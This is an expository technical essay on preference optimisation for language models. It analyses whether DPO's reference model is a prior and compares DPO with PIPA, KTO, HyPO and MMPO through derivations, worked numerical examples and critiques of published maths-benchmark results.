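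Held-out loss and accuracy are much less useful for detecting overoptimisation. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate, and training loss predicted the win rate no better. Detecting overoptimisation therefore requires generating and judging responses at several checkpoints within the first epoch, because the best checkpoint may come early. Generating responses is also the only way to find out whether displacement is harmful. In the refusal experiment, logging the probabilities of the chosen responses would have shown that they fell, but only the models' answers to unsafe prompts showed that the models had begun to comply.

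## Is DPO's reference model a prior?

A prior is the usual way to prevent overfitting, and DPO's reference model looks like one. It reflects what the language model had learned before it saw any preference labels, and the DPO loss measures every change in the policy against it. Several papers therefore call it a prior. The name matters in practice, because anyone who takes it literally will expect that enough labels can correct a bad reference model.

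### What unlimited labels do

An ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulate, as the coin example showed, but DPO's reference model need not. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited labels compare every pair of responses, and the policy can be any distribution, then DPO recovers the reward differences exactly. The policy it returns is still proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, in which the reference model's weight does not shrink as labels are added.

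The table shows the result for responses A, B and C at $\beta=1$, first with the reference model from the earlier example and then with one that already favours the best response.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| DPO policy trained from it | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Better reference model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| DPO policy trained from it | 2% | 15% | 83% |

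More labels would not bring the two policies any closer. Writing out the margin shows why:

$$\text{margin}=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

Statisticians would call the second logarithm an offset, a known quantity that enters a model with a fixed coefficient. An offset is part of the definition of the quantity being estimated, whereas a prior expresses a belief about that quantity, so the reference model in the DPO loss is not a prior in the ordinary sense. A training run that stops early will also stay near the reference model because it started there. This resembles the effect of a prior, but it comes from the optimiser, not the loss.

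The papers that call the reference model a prior do not all use the word in the same sense, though, and in one of those senses the description is correct.

### A prior over responses

Korbak and colleagues place the prior on the response. Before the reward is considered, a response $y$ has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ then acts as the evidence, and the optimum of the RLHF objective is the posterior. Drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward available, gives samples from exactly this posterior. With the original reference model and $\beta=1$, this procedure keeps every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As.

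Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is then a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof and notes that the result was already known from research on control as inference. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates two mistakes, choosing a bad target distribution and approximating a good one badly. It also connects training with methods that don't change the model, since discarding unacceptable samples is another way to draw from a posterior. They concede that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

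The algebra is right, but the evidence in this reading is a single imagined event, the response passing the filter, rather than the set of preference labels. More labels make the rewards more accurate but do not make the filter stricter, so a prior over responses can be valid even though its influence never fades as labels accumulate.

The reference model's influence would fade as data accumulated if the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ were applied once per data point. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) in effect does this by multiplying the expected reward in the RLHF objective by the number of data points $n$ and leaving the KL penalty unchanged. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(nr/\beta)$, and the paper's version of DPO uses $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and the true rewards of A, B and C, ten data points are enough to give C more than 99.9%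 of the probability under either reference model.

The reference model loses its influence here, but A and B disappear with it. That would be the right conclusion if the unknown were which response is best, but it is less attractive to a developer who wants varied answers. For a single dataset the two conventions are interchangeable, because $\beta=1{,}000$ with 1,000 comparisons in this version is equivalent to $\beta=1$ in the usual one. They give different results when somebody doubles the data without changing $\beta$.

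### A prior over policies

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, make a stronger claim, that DPO itself is a MAP estimate. They train a strong model on sequences of actions that a weaker model produced while attempting tasks such as online shopping, and they use the weaker model as the reference. Their prior assigns a density to each whole policy:

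$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\big(-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

An appendix claims that minimising the negative log-posterior gives the DPO loss. Multiplying the likelihood of $n$ preference pairs by this prior and taking logarithms gives something else:

$$-\log p(\pi\mid\text{data})=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(\text{margin}_i)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\text{constant}.$$

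The sum is the DPO loss, up to a factor of $n$. Standard DPO has nothing corresponding to the KL term, so it is maximum likelihood, not the MAP estimate under this prior. The loss that Ye and colleagues use in their main text includes an explicit KL term, so their method differs from DPO. That loss does not match the stated prior either, because it averages the first term over the $n$ pairs without dividing $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ by $n$. This corresponds to a prior proportional to $\exp(-n\beta\,\mathrm{KL})$, which gets stronger with every new pair, so its influence never fades either.

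It also matters where such a prior is centred. Ye and colleagues' penalty measures the distance to the weak model, so if the preference pairs carry no information, the loss is lowest at the weak model. The paper says instead that training will fall back on the strong model's supervised fine-tuning.

Adding the KL term would also not reliably prevent overfitting. In the example about South Africa's president, the reference model gives "Jacob Zuma" a probability of about 5%. Eliminating that answer and rescaling the others gives a KL divergence of $-\log(1-0.05)=0.05$ nats, which at $\beta=0.1$ adds 0.005 to the loss. Driving the margin to infinity lowers the loss by 0.69. With a single label and a flexible policy, the MAP estimate under this prior therefore still has an infinite margin. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ averages over the responses that the policy generates,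 so a response that the policy has stopped generating has little effect on it.

A loss that does have the MAP form appears in *RLHF and IIA* under the name inclusive learning. It takes $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ itself as the reward, without dividing by the reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IL}}(\pi)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i})}{\pi(y_{w,i})+\pi(y_{l,i})}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

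As the sum grows, the KL term stays the same size, so the reference model's influence shrinks, as a prior's should. With unlimited labels, both reference models in the table above would lead to the same policy of 9% A, 24% B and 67% C.

Xu and colleagues show how inclusive learning can go wrong. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first of two kinds of message. If each kind has ten equivalent wordings, inclusive learning with plentiful data gives the first kind a probability of 60%. If the second kind has 100 wordings instead, the first kind's probability drops to 13%, even though people's preferences are the same, because each wording gets its own share of the probability. Long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour longer answers.

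Ordinary DPO avoids this problem when the data are pairs. In the simulation, the reference model gives the first kind 80% probability, so at $\beta=1$ the DPO target gives it 86%, however many wordings the second kind has. Unlike the comparisons, the reference model contains information about how to divide probability among many ways of saying the same thing, which is a good reason for not wanting its influence to fade.

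Other methods use something else as the prior. Prior-informed preference alignment (PIPA) treats the reference model as the distribution of bad responses, and MaPPO takes its prior knowledge from a reward model's scores.

### Preferences as ratios of densities

The distribution that inclusive learning approaches has a meaning of its own. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call it the annotator's implicit preference distribution $p^*$. They assume that an annotator chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities under it:

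$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $r=\log p^*$. If the comparisons cover every possible pair, the best-fitting reward function satisfies $\exp(r)\propto p^*$, so training a reward model amounts to estimating a probability density.

Learning from pairwise preferences is an unusual kind of density estimation because it needs no samples from the density. In one test, Dumoulin and colleagues defined a density with two peaks on the interval from −10 to 10. They drew 32,768 pairs of points uniformly from the interval, simulated a choice for each pair and fitted a small network to the choices. The network recovered both peaks. Uniformly drawn points carry no information about where the peaks are, so the network must have learned their locations from the choices.

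What a comparison informs us about is the ratio $p^*(y_1)/p^*(y_2)$. Substituting DPO's implicit reward for $r$ gives

$$\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\propto p^*(y\mid x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p^*(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO therefore uses the labels to estimate how the policy should differ from the reference model. At $\beta=1$, it multiplies the reference distribution by the annotator's distribution $p^*$ and rescales the product. Unlimited labels would determine $p^*$ but leave the reference distribution unchanged, which agrees with reading the reference model as an offset.

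We don't yet know whether annotators have anything like a distribution over texts. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that pooling annotators with diverse views can make this approach fail too. Flexible densities have also proved difficult to estimate this way. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) shows how to estimate them through the gradient of the log-density, and reports representing human beliefs better than earlier methods. It does not cover language model alignment.

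### What comparisons add to samples

The two responses in a comparison are usually drawn from a model, so preference data contains samples as well as comparisons. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) calculates how much the comparisons add when they and the samples depend on the same unknown parameter $\theta$. A learner sees $n$ pairs of draws from a distribution $p_\theta$, and a label for each pair that tends to favour the draw with the higher probability under $p_\theta$.

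If the labels are noisy in the Bradley–Terry way, they add to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can locate a parameter. Write $\ell$ for the difference between the log-probabilities of the two draws. Each label then adds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(-\ell)\,\nabla_\theta\ell\,\nabla_\theta\ell^{\top}\big].$$

For a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, $\nabla_\theta\ell$ is the difference between the two draws, and the expected square of this difference is 2. Since $\sigma(\ell)\sigma(-\ell)$ is at most 1/4, a label adds at most 0.5 to the 2 units of information in the draws, which reduces the standard error by at most 11%. Jourdan and colleagues accept that a gain this small cannot explain why preference training helps large language models as much as it does.

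Noise-free labels help far more. In the same example, the label always favours the draw nearer the mean, so it shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. After $n$ labels, the mean must lie between the two nearest midpoints. The width of that interval shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the error of the sample average shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 pairs, the interval is about 0.0035 wide on average, while the average of all 2,000 draws has a standard error of 0.022. Jourdan and colleagues prove that no estimator can beat the $1/n$ rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

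The result needs strong assumptions. The preferences must follow the log-probabilities exactly, the labels must be informative about every direction in which the parameter could move, and different parameter values must imply different rankings of some draws. Normal and Laplace distributions satisfy these conditions, but exponential distributions do not, because every one of them gives the smaller draw the higher density, so the labels contain no information about the parameter. Jourdan and colleagues also call it unrealistic to assume that a fixed preference dataset comes from the target distribution. Their setting is closer to the end point of repeated training on a model's own fresh responses, and they do not claim that their estimator would work for language models.

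Noise-free labels are valuable in the normal example, even though they drive DPO's margins to infinity, because the example has only one unknown number and every label constrains it. A fully flexible policy has a separate unknown for each response, and a label gives only the sign of the difference between two of them. How much preferences add to samples therefore depends on how much structure the pairs share, which the theory does not determine for a language model.

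### Marginal likelihood

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose another statistical reading, which they call MMPO. A marginal likelihood is the probability of some data after summing over hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is a response $z$ that the policy might sample, and each possible $z$ contributes $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\exp(R(z))$, where $R$ combines a reward with $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)$. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so MMPO sums over only the two in the preference pair. The loss is $-\log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the values of $\log\pi_\theta+R$ for the preferred and rejected responses.

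On its own, this loss raises the probability of both responses, with weight $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ on the chosen one and $\sigma(s_l-s_w)$ on the rejected one. The derivation assumes the chosen response has the higher score, but often it doesn't. MMPO rescales $R$ to between 0 and 1, so for the pair about South Africa's president the scores are roughly −40 and −4, and nearly all the weight would go to "Jacob Zuma". To enforce the right order, Najafi and Fyshe add a second term modelled on DPO, $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$.

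But $\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ equals $s_w-\log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, so the two terms combine to

$$-\log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)=-s_w.$$

Only the $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ in $s_w$ depends on the policy, so the loss in the published code has the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The rejected response, the reference model and $\beta$ don't affect this gradient. Najafi and Fyshe find MMPO remarkably insensitive to $\beta$ and suggest that rescaling the scores within each batch is the main reason, but the cancellation is a simpler explanation.

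Their experiments still give a useful comparison of DPO with further fine-tuning on chosen responses. They trained four models for up to five epochs on about 73,000 pairs. Two language models judged the trained models' answers to 805 questions from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark against those of the model before preference training, with a correction for length. The table gives the best win rate over all settings and the average accuracy on ten tests of general ability at that setting.

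| Model | Win rate, MMPO | Win rate, DPO | Accuracy, MMPO | Accuracy, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 68.1% | 16.3% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 67.5% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.3% | 51.5% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.4% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 57.4% |

With a win rate of 16.3%, the smallest model was much worse after DPO than before, which suggests a problem with the baseline. Najafi and Fyshe tried $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, but not at the common default of 0.1. They selected hyperparameters by how often the chosen response scored higher on held-out pairs, a measure that Rafailov and colleagues found almost unrelated to win rate. On the 8-billion-parameter model, where Najafi and Fyshe trained only small added matrices (LoRA), DPO came out ahead on both measures.

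Removing the DPO-style term leaves the true marginal-likelihood loss. In a test on the 360-million-parameter model, this slightly raised the win rate and lowered the best accuracy. That loss can put most of its weight on the rejected response, so some of the gain probably comes from training on UltraFeedback's responses, regardless of which one the label favours.

### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

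Data eventually correct an ordinary prior that is wrong, but the influence of DPO's reference model never fades, so its mistakes persist. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, study what they call pessimistic pairs, in which the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and training has raised the policy's $\Delta_\theta$ to $-1$. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but because $\Delta_\theta$ is 2 higher than $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, the pair's weight in DPO's gradient has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

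A stronger reference model helps only in part. One comparison on UltraFeedback used three reference models based on Llama-3-8B. The strongest had already gone through preference training with SimPO, which leaves the reference model out of the loss, but it still ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

Their correction, HyPO, changes one term of the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\}]\big).$$

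HyPO is the same as DPO when the reference model agrees with the label. When the reference model disagrees, HyPO treats it as neutral, which raises the weight in the example from 0.119 to 0.731. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a language model as judge. A rise in win rate from 20% to 28%, for example, is a 40% relative improvement.

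Some of the pairs that HyPO corrects do not need correcting. In the pair about South Africa's president, the reference model gives "Jacob Zuma" a higher probability largely because it is shorter. HyPO would raise the weight on that pair from 0.43 to 0.97 and keep it high until the long string was about as likely as the short one, which is a strange thing to train a language model to do. The 45% presumably includes many pairs like this.

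HyPO also changes the result of training on unlimited labels. Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses and the reference model favours one of them by 3 nats. DPO leaves the gap at 3, as the RLHF objective requires when the rewards are equal. HyPO uses the reference model only for the half of the labels that agree with it, so its loss is lowest at a gap of 1.5. This may suit a developer who distrusts the reference model, but it makes the use of the reference model depend on each label, and labels can be wrong. If an annotator picks the worse answer and the reference model had ranked the pair correctly, HyPO ignores that ranking and trains harder on the mistake than DPO would.

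## How does prior-informed preference alignment (PIPA) work, and does it help?

Prior-informed preference alignment (PIPA) turns the idea of a prior over responses into a fixed constraint on the estimate. In its setup, each response has a label $c$, which is 1 if the response is good and 0 if it is bad. For maths problems with known answers, a program can produce these labels. The developer wants the distribution of good responses, $p(y\mid x,c=1)$. Supervised fine-tuning on the good examples gives the maximum likelihood estimate of this distribution, but it ignores the bad examples. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood is about as accurate as an estimate can be, so Li, Wang and Liu (2025) begin *PIPA* by asking how the bad examples could help.

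The log-likelihood of one labelled response splits into two parts:

$$\log p(y,c\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid x,c).$$

If the good and bad distributions have separate parameters, a bad example affects the estimates of the bad distribution and of how common bad responses are. It affects the estimate of the good distribution only if a constraint links the two distributions.

Suppose we know that a model writes response A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that half of its responses are good. Among the bad responses, 80% are A and 20% are B. Since A's overall 60% is the average of its shares among the good and bad responses, A must make up 40% of the good ones. The same calculation gives 40% for B and 20% for C. We found the distribution of good responses without seeing any good examples, but only because we knew the overall distribution.

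PIPA's link does not need pairs of responses, unlike the links used in some other work. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the ratio of their probabilities under the target distribution, so a rejected response is evidence that the target gives it a lower probability than the preferred one. Jourdan and colleagues likewise let samples and comparisons depend on the same parameter.

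### Two constraints

Bayes' rule turns the distribution of good responses into a prediction about the label:

$$p(c=1\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x,c=1)\,p(c=1\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

PIPA trains two terms in the numerator, the policy $f(y\mid x)$, which represents the distribution of good responses, and a *value head* $g(x)$, which estimates the share of responses to prompt $x$ that are good. A frozen language model, $p_{\text{prior}}$, supplies the prior knowledge. PIPA's two variants differ in which distribution they set equal to $p_{\text{prior}}$.

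PIPA-M fixes the overall (marginal) distribution of responses, so that $p(y\mid x)=p_{\text{prior}}(y\mid x)$. The predicted chance that a response is good is then

$$F_M=\frac{f\,g}{p_{\text{prior}}}.$$

PIPA-N fixes the distribution of bad (negative) responses, so that $p(y\mid x,c=0)=p_{\text{prior}}(y\mid x)$. The denominator now has a good part and a bad part:

$$F_N=\frac{f\,g}{f\,g+p_{\text{prior}}(1-g)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{f}{p_{\text{prior}}}+\log\frac{g}{1-g}\Big).$$

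Training maximises the likelihood of the labels, so the loss is $-\log F$ for a good response and $-\log(1-F)$ for a bad one. PIPA-N is therefore a logistic regression whose score is the log-ratio plus a learned intercept.

$F_M$ is a probability only if $f\le p_{\text{prior}}/g$. If 90% of the prior model's responses to a prompt are good, the distribution of good responses cannot differ much from the overall one, and no response can be more than 1.11 times as common among good responses as it is overall. The limit also bounds the KL divergence of $f$ from the prior at $\log(1/g)$, which is 0.69 nats when half the responses are good. Under the exact constraint, PIPA-M is therefore far more conservative than DPO, which can require log-ratio gaps of 20 nats or more.

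Li and colleagues observe that violations of the limit are rare, so their training code clips $F_M$ to at most $1-10^{-6}$ on bad examples instead of enforcing the limit exactly. A standard clipping function passes no gradient beyond its limit, so a bad example that crosses it would incur a loss of 13.8 but would not lower the policy's probability of that example. $F_N$ always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping.

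### One token in numbers

In practice Li and colleagues apply these formulas to each token, with its own label $c_t$. They assume that the label depends only on the text up to and including that token, which makes the likelihood a product over tokens and the loss a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t:\,c_t=1}\log F_t-\sum_{t:\,c_t=0}\log(1-F_t).$$

Here $f$ and $p_{\text{prior}}$ are next-token probabilities, and $g$ estimates the chance of a "correct" label from the text before the token. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the prior. The value head is a two-layer network attached to the policy's transformer, and it adds less than 1% to the parameter count.

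If a token has a prior probability of 0.2, the policy gives it 0.3, and $g=0.5$ at that point, PIPA-M predicts a "correct" label with probability $0.3\times0.5/0.2=0.75$. For PIPA-N, the odds are $0.3\times0.5/(0.2\times0.5)=1.5$, so the probability is 0.6.

| | PIPA-M | PIPA-N |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of "correct" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Loss if the label is "correct" | 0.288 | 0.511 |
| Loss if the label is "incorrect" | 1.386 | 0.916 |
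| Upward push on $\log f$ if "correct" | 1 | 0.4 |
| Downward push on $\log f$ if "incorrect" | 3 | 0.6 |

Under PIPA-M, a token that raises the chance of success from 50% to 75% should be 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the prior. A token that leaves the chance of success unchanged should keep its prior probability. Li and colleagues call this credit assignment and count it as an advantage over DPO, which gives every token of a response the same weight.

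The last two rows come from differentiating the losses. For a correct token, the PIPA-M loss is $-\log f-\log g+\log p_{\text{prior}}$. The prior is constant, so the policy's gradient is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning. For an incorrect token, the downward push is $F_M/(1-F_M)$, which grows quickly as $F_M$ nears 1. DPO's push on the chosen response fades as the margin grows, but PIPA-M's push on correct tokens never fades. This should offer some protection against likelihood displacement. PIPA-N's pushes do fade, because they are $1-F_N$ on correct tokens and $F_N$ on incorrect ones.

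Many datasets have one label for a whole answer, and PIPA then copies that label to every token. This breaks the assumption behind the product, because whether an answer is right depends on later tokens, and once we know the first token's label, we know them all. For a 200-token answer, the loss treats one judgment as 200 separate observations. This loss is therefore not the likelihood of the data Li and colleagues have, although they describe PIPA as maximum likelihood with a constraint. Labels for each step of a solution fit the assumption better, but the tokens within a step still share one label.

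### DPO and KTO in the same framework

Suppose somebody draws one response from the good distribution $f$ and another, independently, from the bad distribution, then shuffles them. If the bad distribution is the reference model, what is the chance that $y_1$ is the good one? There are two possible histories. Either $y_1$ came from $f$ and $y_2$ from the reference model, or the other way round. By Bayes' rule, with even odds beforehand,

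$$P(y_1\text{ is good})=\frac{f(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{f(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,f(y_2)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{f(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{f(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\Big).$$

The negative logarithm of this is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$. In the pair about South Africa's president, the log-ratios were +2 and −1, so this formula gives the chosen answer a 95% chance of being the good one, compared with 57% under DPO with $\beta=0.1$.

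The appendix in which Li and colleagues prove the equivalence has no $\beta$ at all, and they do not explain how other values enter, although they run DPO at 0.1. One can work it out by asking which good distribution would produce the loss at a general $\beta$. It must satisfy $p_{\text{good}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{good}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

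At $\beta=0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power. If a response is 1.5 times as common among good responses as among bad ones, its reference probability is multiplied by about 58 before rescaling. The policy then greatly exaggerates the difference between good and bad responses, so it no longer estimates the good distribution, which is the policy's purpose in PIPA.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is PIPA's closest relative because it also learns from single responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gambles. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain. KTO gives each response a value that depends on its log-ratio $h$. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025)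 writes it out as

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h-z_0)\big)&\text{if the response is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h)\big)&\text{if it is undesirable,}\end{cases}\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Training maximises the average value. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of desirable and undesirable responses, and a larger $\beta$ makes the value level off sooner. Since $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, a desirable response has a high value only if the policy has raised its probability more than that of its typical output. KTO estimates $z_0$ from each batch and does not backpropagate through it.

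With $\beta$ and both weights equal to 1, KTO's $\sigma(h-z_0)$ is PIPA-N's formula with the learned intercept replaced by $-z_0$. This amounts to assuming that the share of good responses is $1/(1+e^{z_0})$, which is 50% when the policy equals the reference model and 5% at a KL divergence of 3 nats. Li and colleagues reasonably call this assumption heuristic, since the share of good responses in a dataset does not depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. PIPA-N instead learns the share through the value head.

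KTO also sums probabilities, whereas maximum likelihood sums their logarithms. If the policy gives the observed label only a 5% chance, the example gets a weight of 0.95 in the update under log-likelihood and 0.05 under KTO. KTO thus largely ignores labels that the policy strongly contradicts, which may help if those labels are wrong. Because it sums probabilities, KTO is not a maximum likelihood estimate under any constraint, so it is a special case of PIPA only in a loose sense.

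KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters when Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into two separately labelled responses. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. The researchers still conclude that no single loss of this kind is best in every setting.

### Do rejected responses come from the reference model?

The derivation of DPO above assumes that the rejected response comes from the reference model and the chosen one from a better source. In much preference data, both responses come from the same model and an annotator ranks them. The earlier example with A, B and C, where annotators compare pairs drawn from the reference model, shows how much this mismatch matters. The last three rows give the policies each method would reach with unlimited labels, where each pair is given to PIPA as one good and one bad response.

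| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chosen responses | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Rejected responses | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| PIPA-M policy | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| PIPA-N policy | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| DPO policy, β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |

The rejected responses are clearly worse than the reference model's, so PIPA-N's constraint is false. PIPA-M's constraint is exactly true, because chosen and rejected responses average out to the reference model. PIPA-M still ends with the less useful policy, because it accurately estimates a weak standard of goodness, which is being chosen over one other response. It correctly recovers the distribution of chosen responses, as supervised fine-tuning would, but nearly half of those responses are A, the worst one. PIPA-N's false constraint makes it overshoot that distribution and end up close to DPO.

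DPO does not need the constraint. The Bradley–Terry likelihood takes both responses as given and models only the label, so with a flexible policy and enough data, where the responses came from doesn't affect the result. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proves a bound for models of this kind, which predict labels given the responses. If the true model is one of $N$ candidates, the chance that maximum likelihood picks one whose label predictions are more than $\varepsilon$ from the true ones is at most $Ne^{-n\varepsilon}$ after $n$ labels. PIPA's constraint is therefore one possible explanation of the DPO loss, but for data like these the Bradley–Terry explanation is more plausible.

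In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki use neither account and instead estimate the ratio between the densities of preferred and unpreferred responses directly. They argue that when a model such as Bradley–Terry is wrong, more data won't necessarily bring the estimate closer to people's true preferences. In the example, the ratios would be 0.65 for A, 1.60 for B and 3.95 for C.

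When labels mark answers as right or wrong, correct and incorrect answers do not overlap. A prior model that matched the distribution of incorrect answers, as PIPA-N assumes, could then never write a correct one, so the assumption fails for models that solve most of the problems in a benchmark. Taken literally at the level of whole answers, PIPA-N's loss can also come arbitrarily close to zero for any policy that never errs, provided that $g$ approaches 1, so it does not determine how the policy should divide its probability among correct answers. PIPA-M has a definite target, the prior model restricted to its correct answers. Fine-tuning on enough correct samples from the prior model would reach the same target, so the incorrect examples here speed up learning without changing what is learned.

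### Results on maths problems

Li and colleagues tested PIPA only on maths and left other tasks to future work. Their data come from an earlier project, AlphaMath, and consist of correct and incorrect solutions to training problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). DeepSeek-based models wrote the solutions, some as plain reasoning and some with code. Each step also has a rating from −1 to 1, produced by a tree search.

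The experiments used two models, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Each was first fine-tuned on the correct solutions for three epochs, and the result served as the starting policy, DPO's reference model and PIPA's prior. Each then went through one epoch of preference training with LoRA. The paired data matched each correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem and left out the remaining incorrect solutions, while the unpaired data included all solutions. Both datasets were labelled either once per answer or once per step, giving four settings.

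The table gives accuracy in per cent. IPO is the DPO variant with a finite target gap.

| Data and labels | Method | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, per answer | DPO | 68.39 | 46.94 | 67.17 | 47.78 |
| | IPO | 69.14 | 46.94 | 72.33 | 49.96 |
| | KTO | 76.72 | 47.38 | 62.47 | 46.53 |
| | PIPA-M | 79.08 | 50.82 | 73.77 | 51.60 |
| | PIPA-N | 80.29 | 52.32 | 70.89 | 47.26 |
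| Paired, per step | Step-DPO | 68.54 | 46.96 | 66.11 | 48.38 |
| | Step-KTO | 75.44 | 47.38 | 62.47 | 45.64 |
| | PIPA-M | 79.15 | 51.94 | 74.91 | 53.26 |
| | PIPA-N | 78.70 | 52.54 | 73.84 | 49.06 |
| Unpaired, per answer | KTO | 76.04 | 46.72 | 64.44 | 47.08 |
| | PIPA-M | 79.08 | 51.04 | 74.75 | 52.78 |
| | PIPA-N | 80.97 | 52.22 | 74.22 | 52.00 |
| Unpaired, per step | Step-KTO | 76.81 | 46.98 | 64.14 | 45.64 |
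| | PIPA-M | 78.24 | 51.82 | 74.22 | 53.10 |
| | PIPA-N | 79.98 | 52.78 | 72.86 | 52.52 |

PIPA-M beats the best baseline in all 16 comparisons, by 1.4 to 10.3 points. The table does not support the abstract's claim that both variants gain 3 to 10% "across all configurations". With Qwen on paired answers, PIPA-N scores below DPO on MATH (47.26 against 47.78) and below IPO on both benchmarks. PIPA-M's lead is under 3 points in four comparisons.

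Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 1.1 points before accounting for variation in training. Chance could easily explain a lead of 1.4 points, but not one of ten points.

I would worry more about the baselines.

Li and colleagues tried three learning rates for every method, and the chosen rate was always the highest or lowest of the three, so better rates may lie outside that range. For the DeepSeek model, PIPA and KTO used a rate 100 times DPO's. DPO, IPO and Step-DPO scored 46.94, 46.94 and 46.96 on MATH with this model, which suggests that none of the three changed it much. Li and colleagues also kept $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout. They mention no separate validation set, so they may have used the test scores to choose the learning rates.

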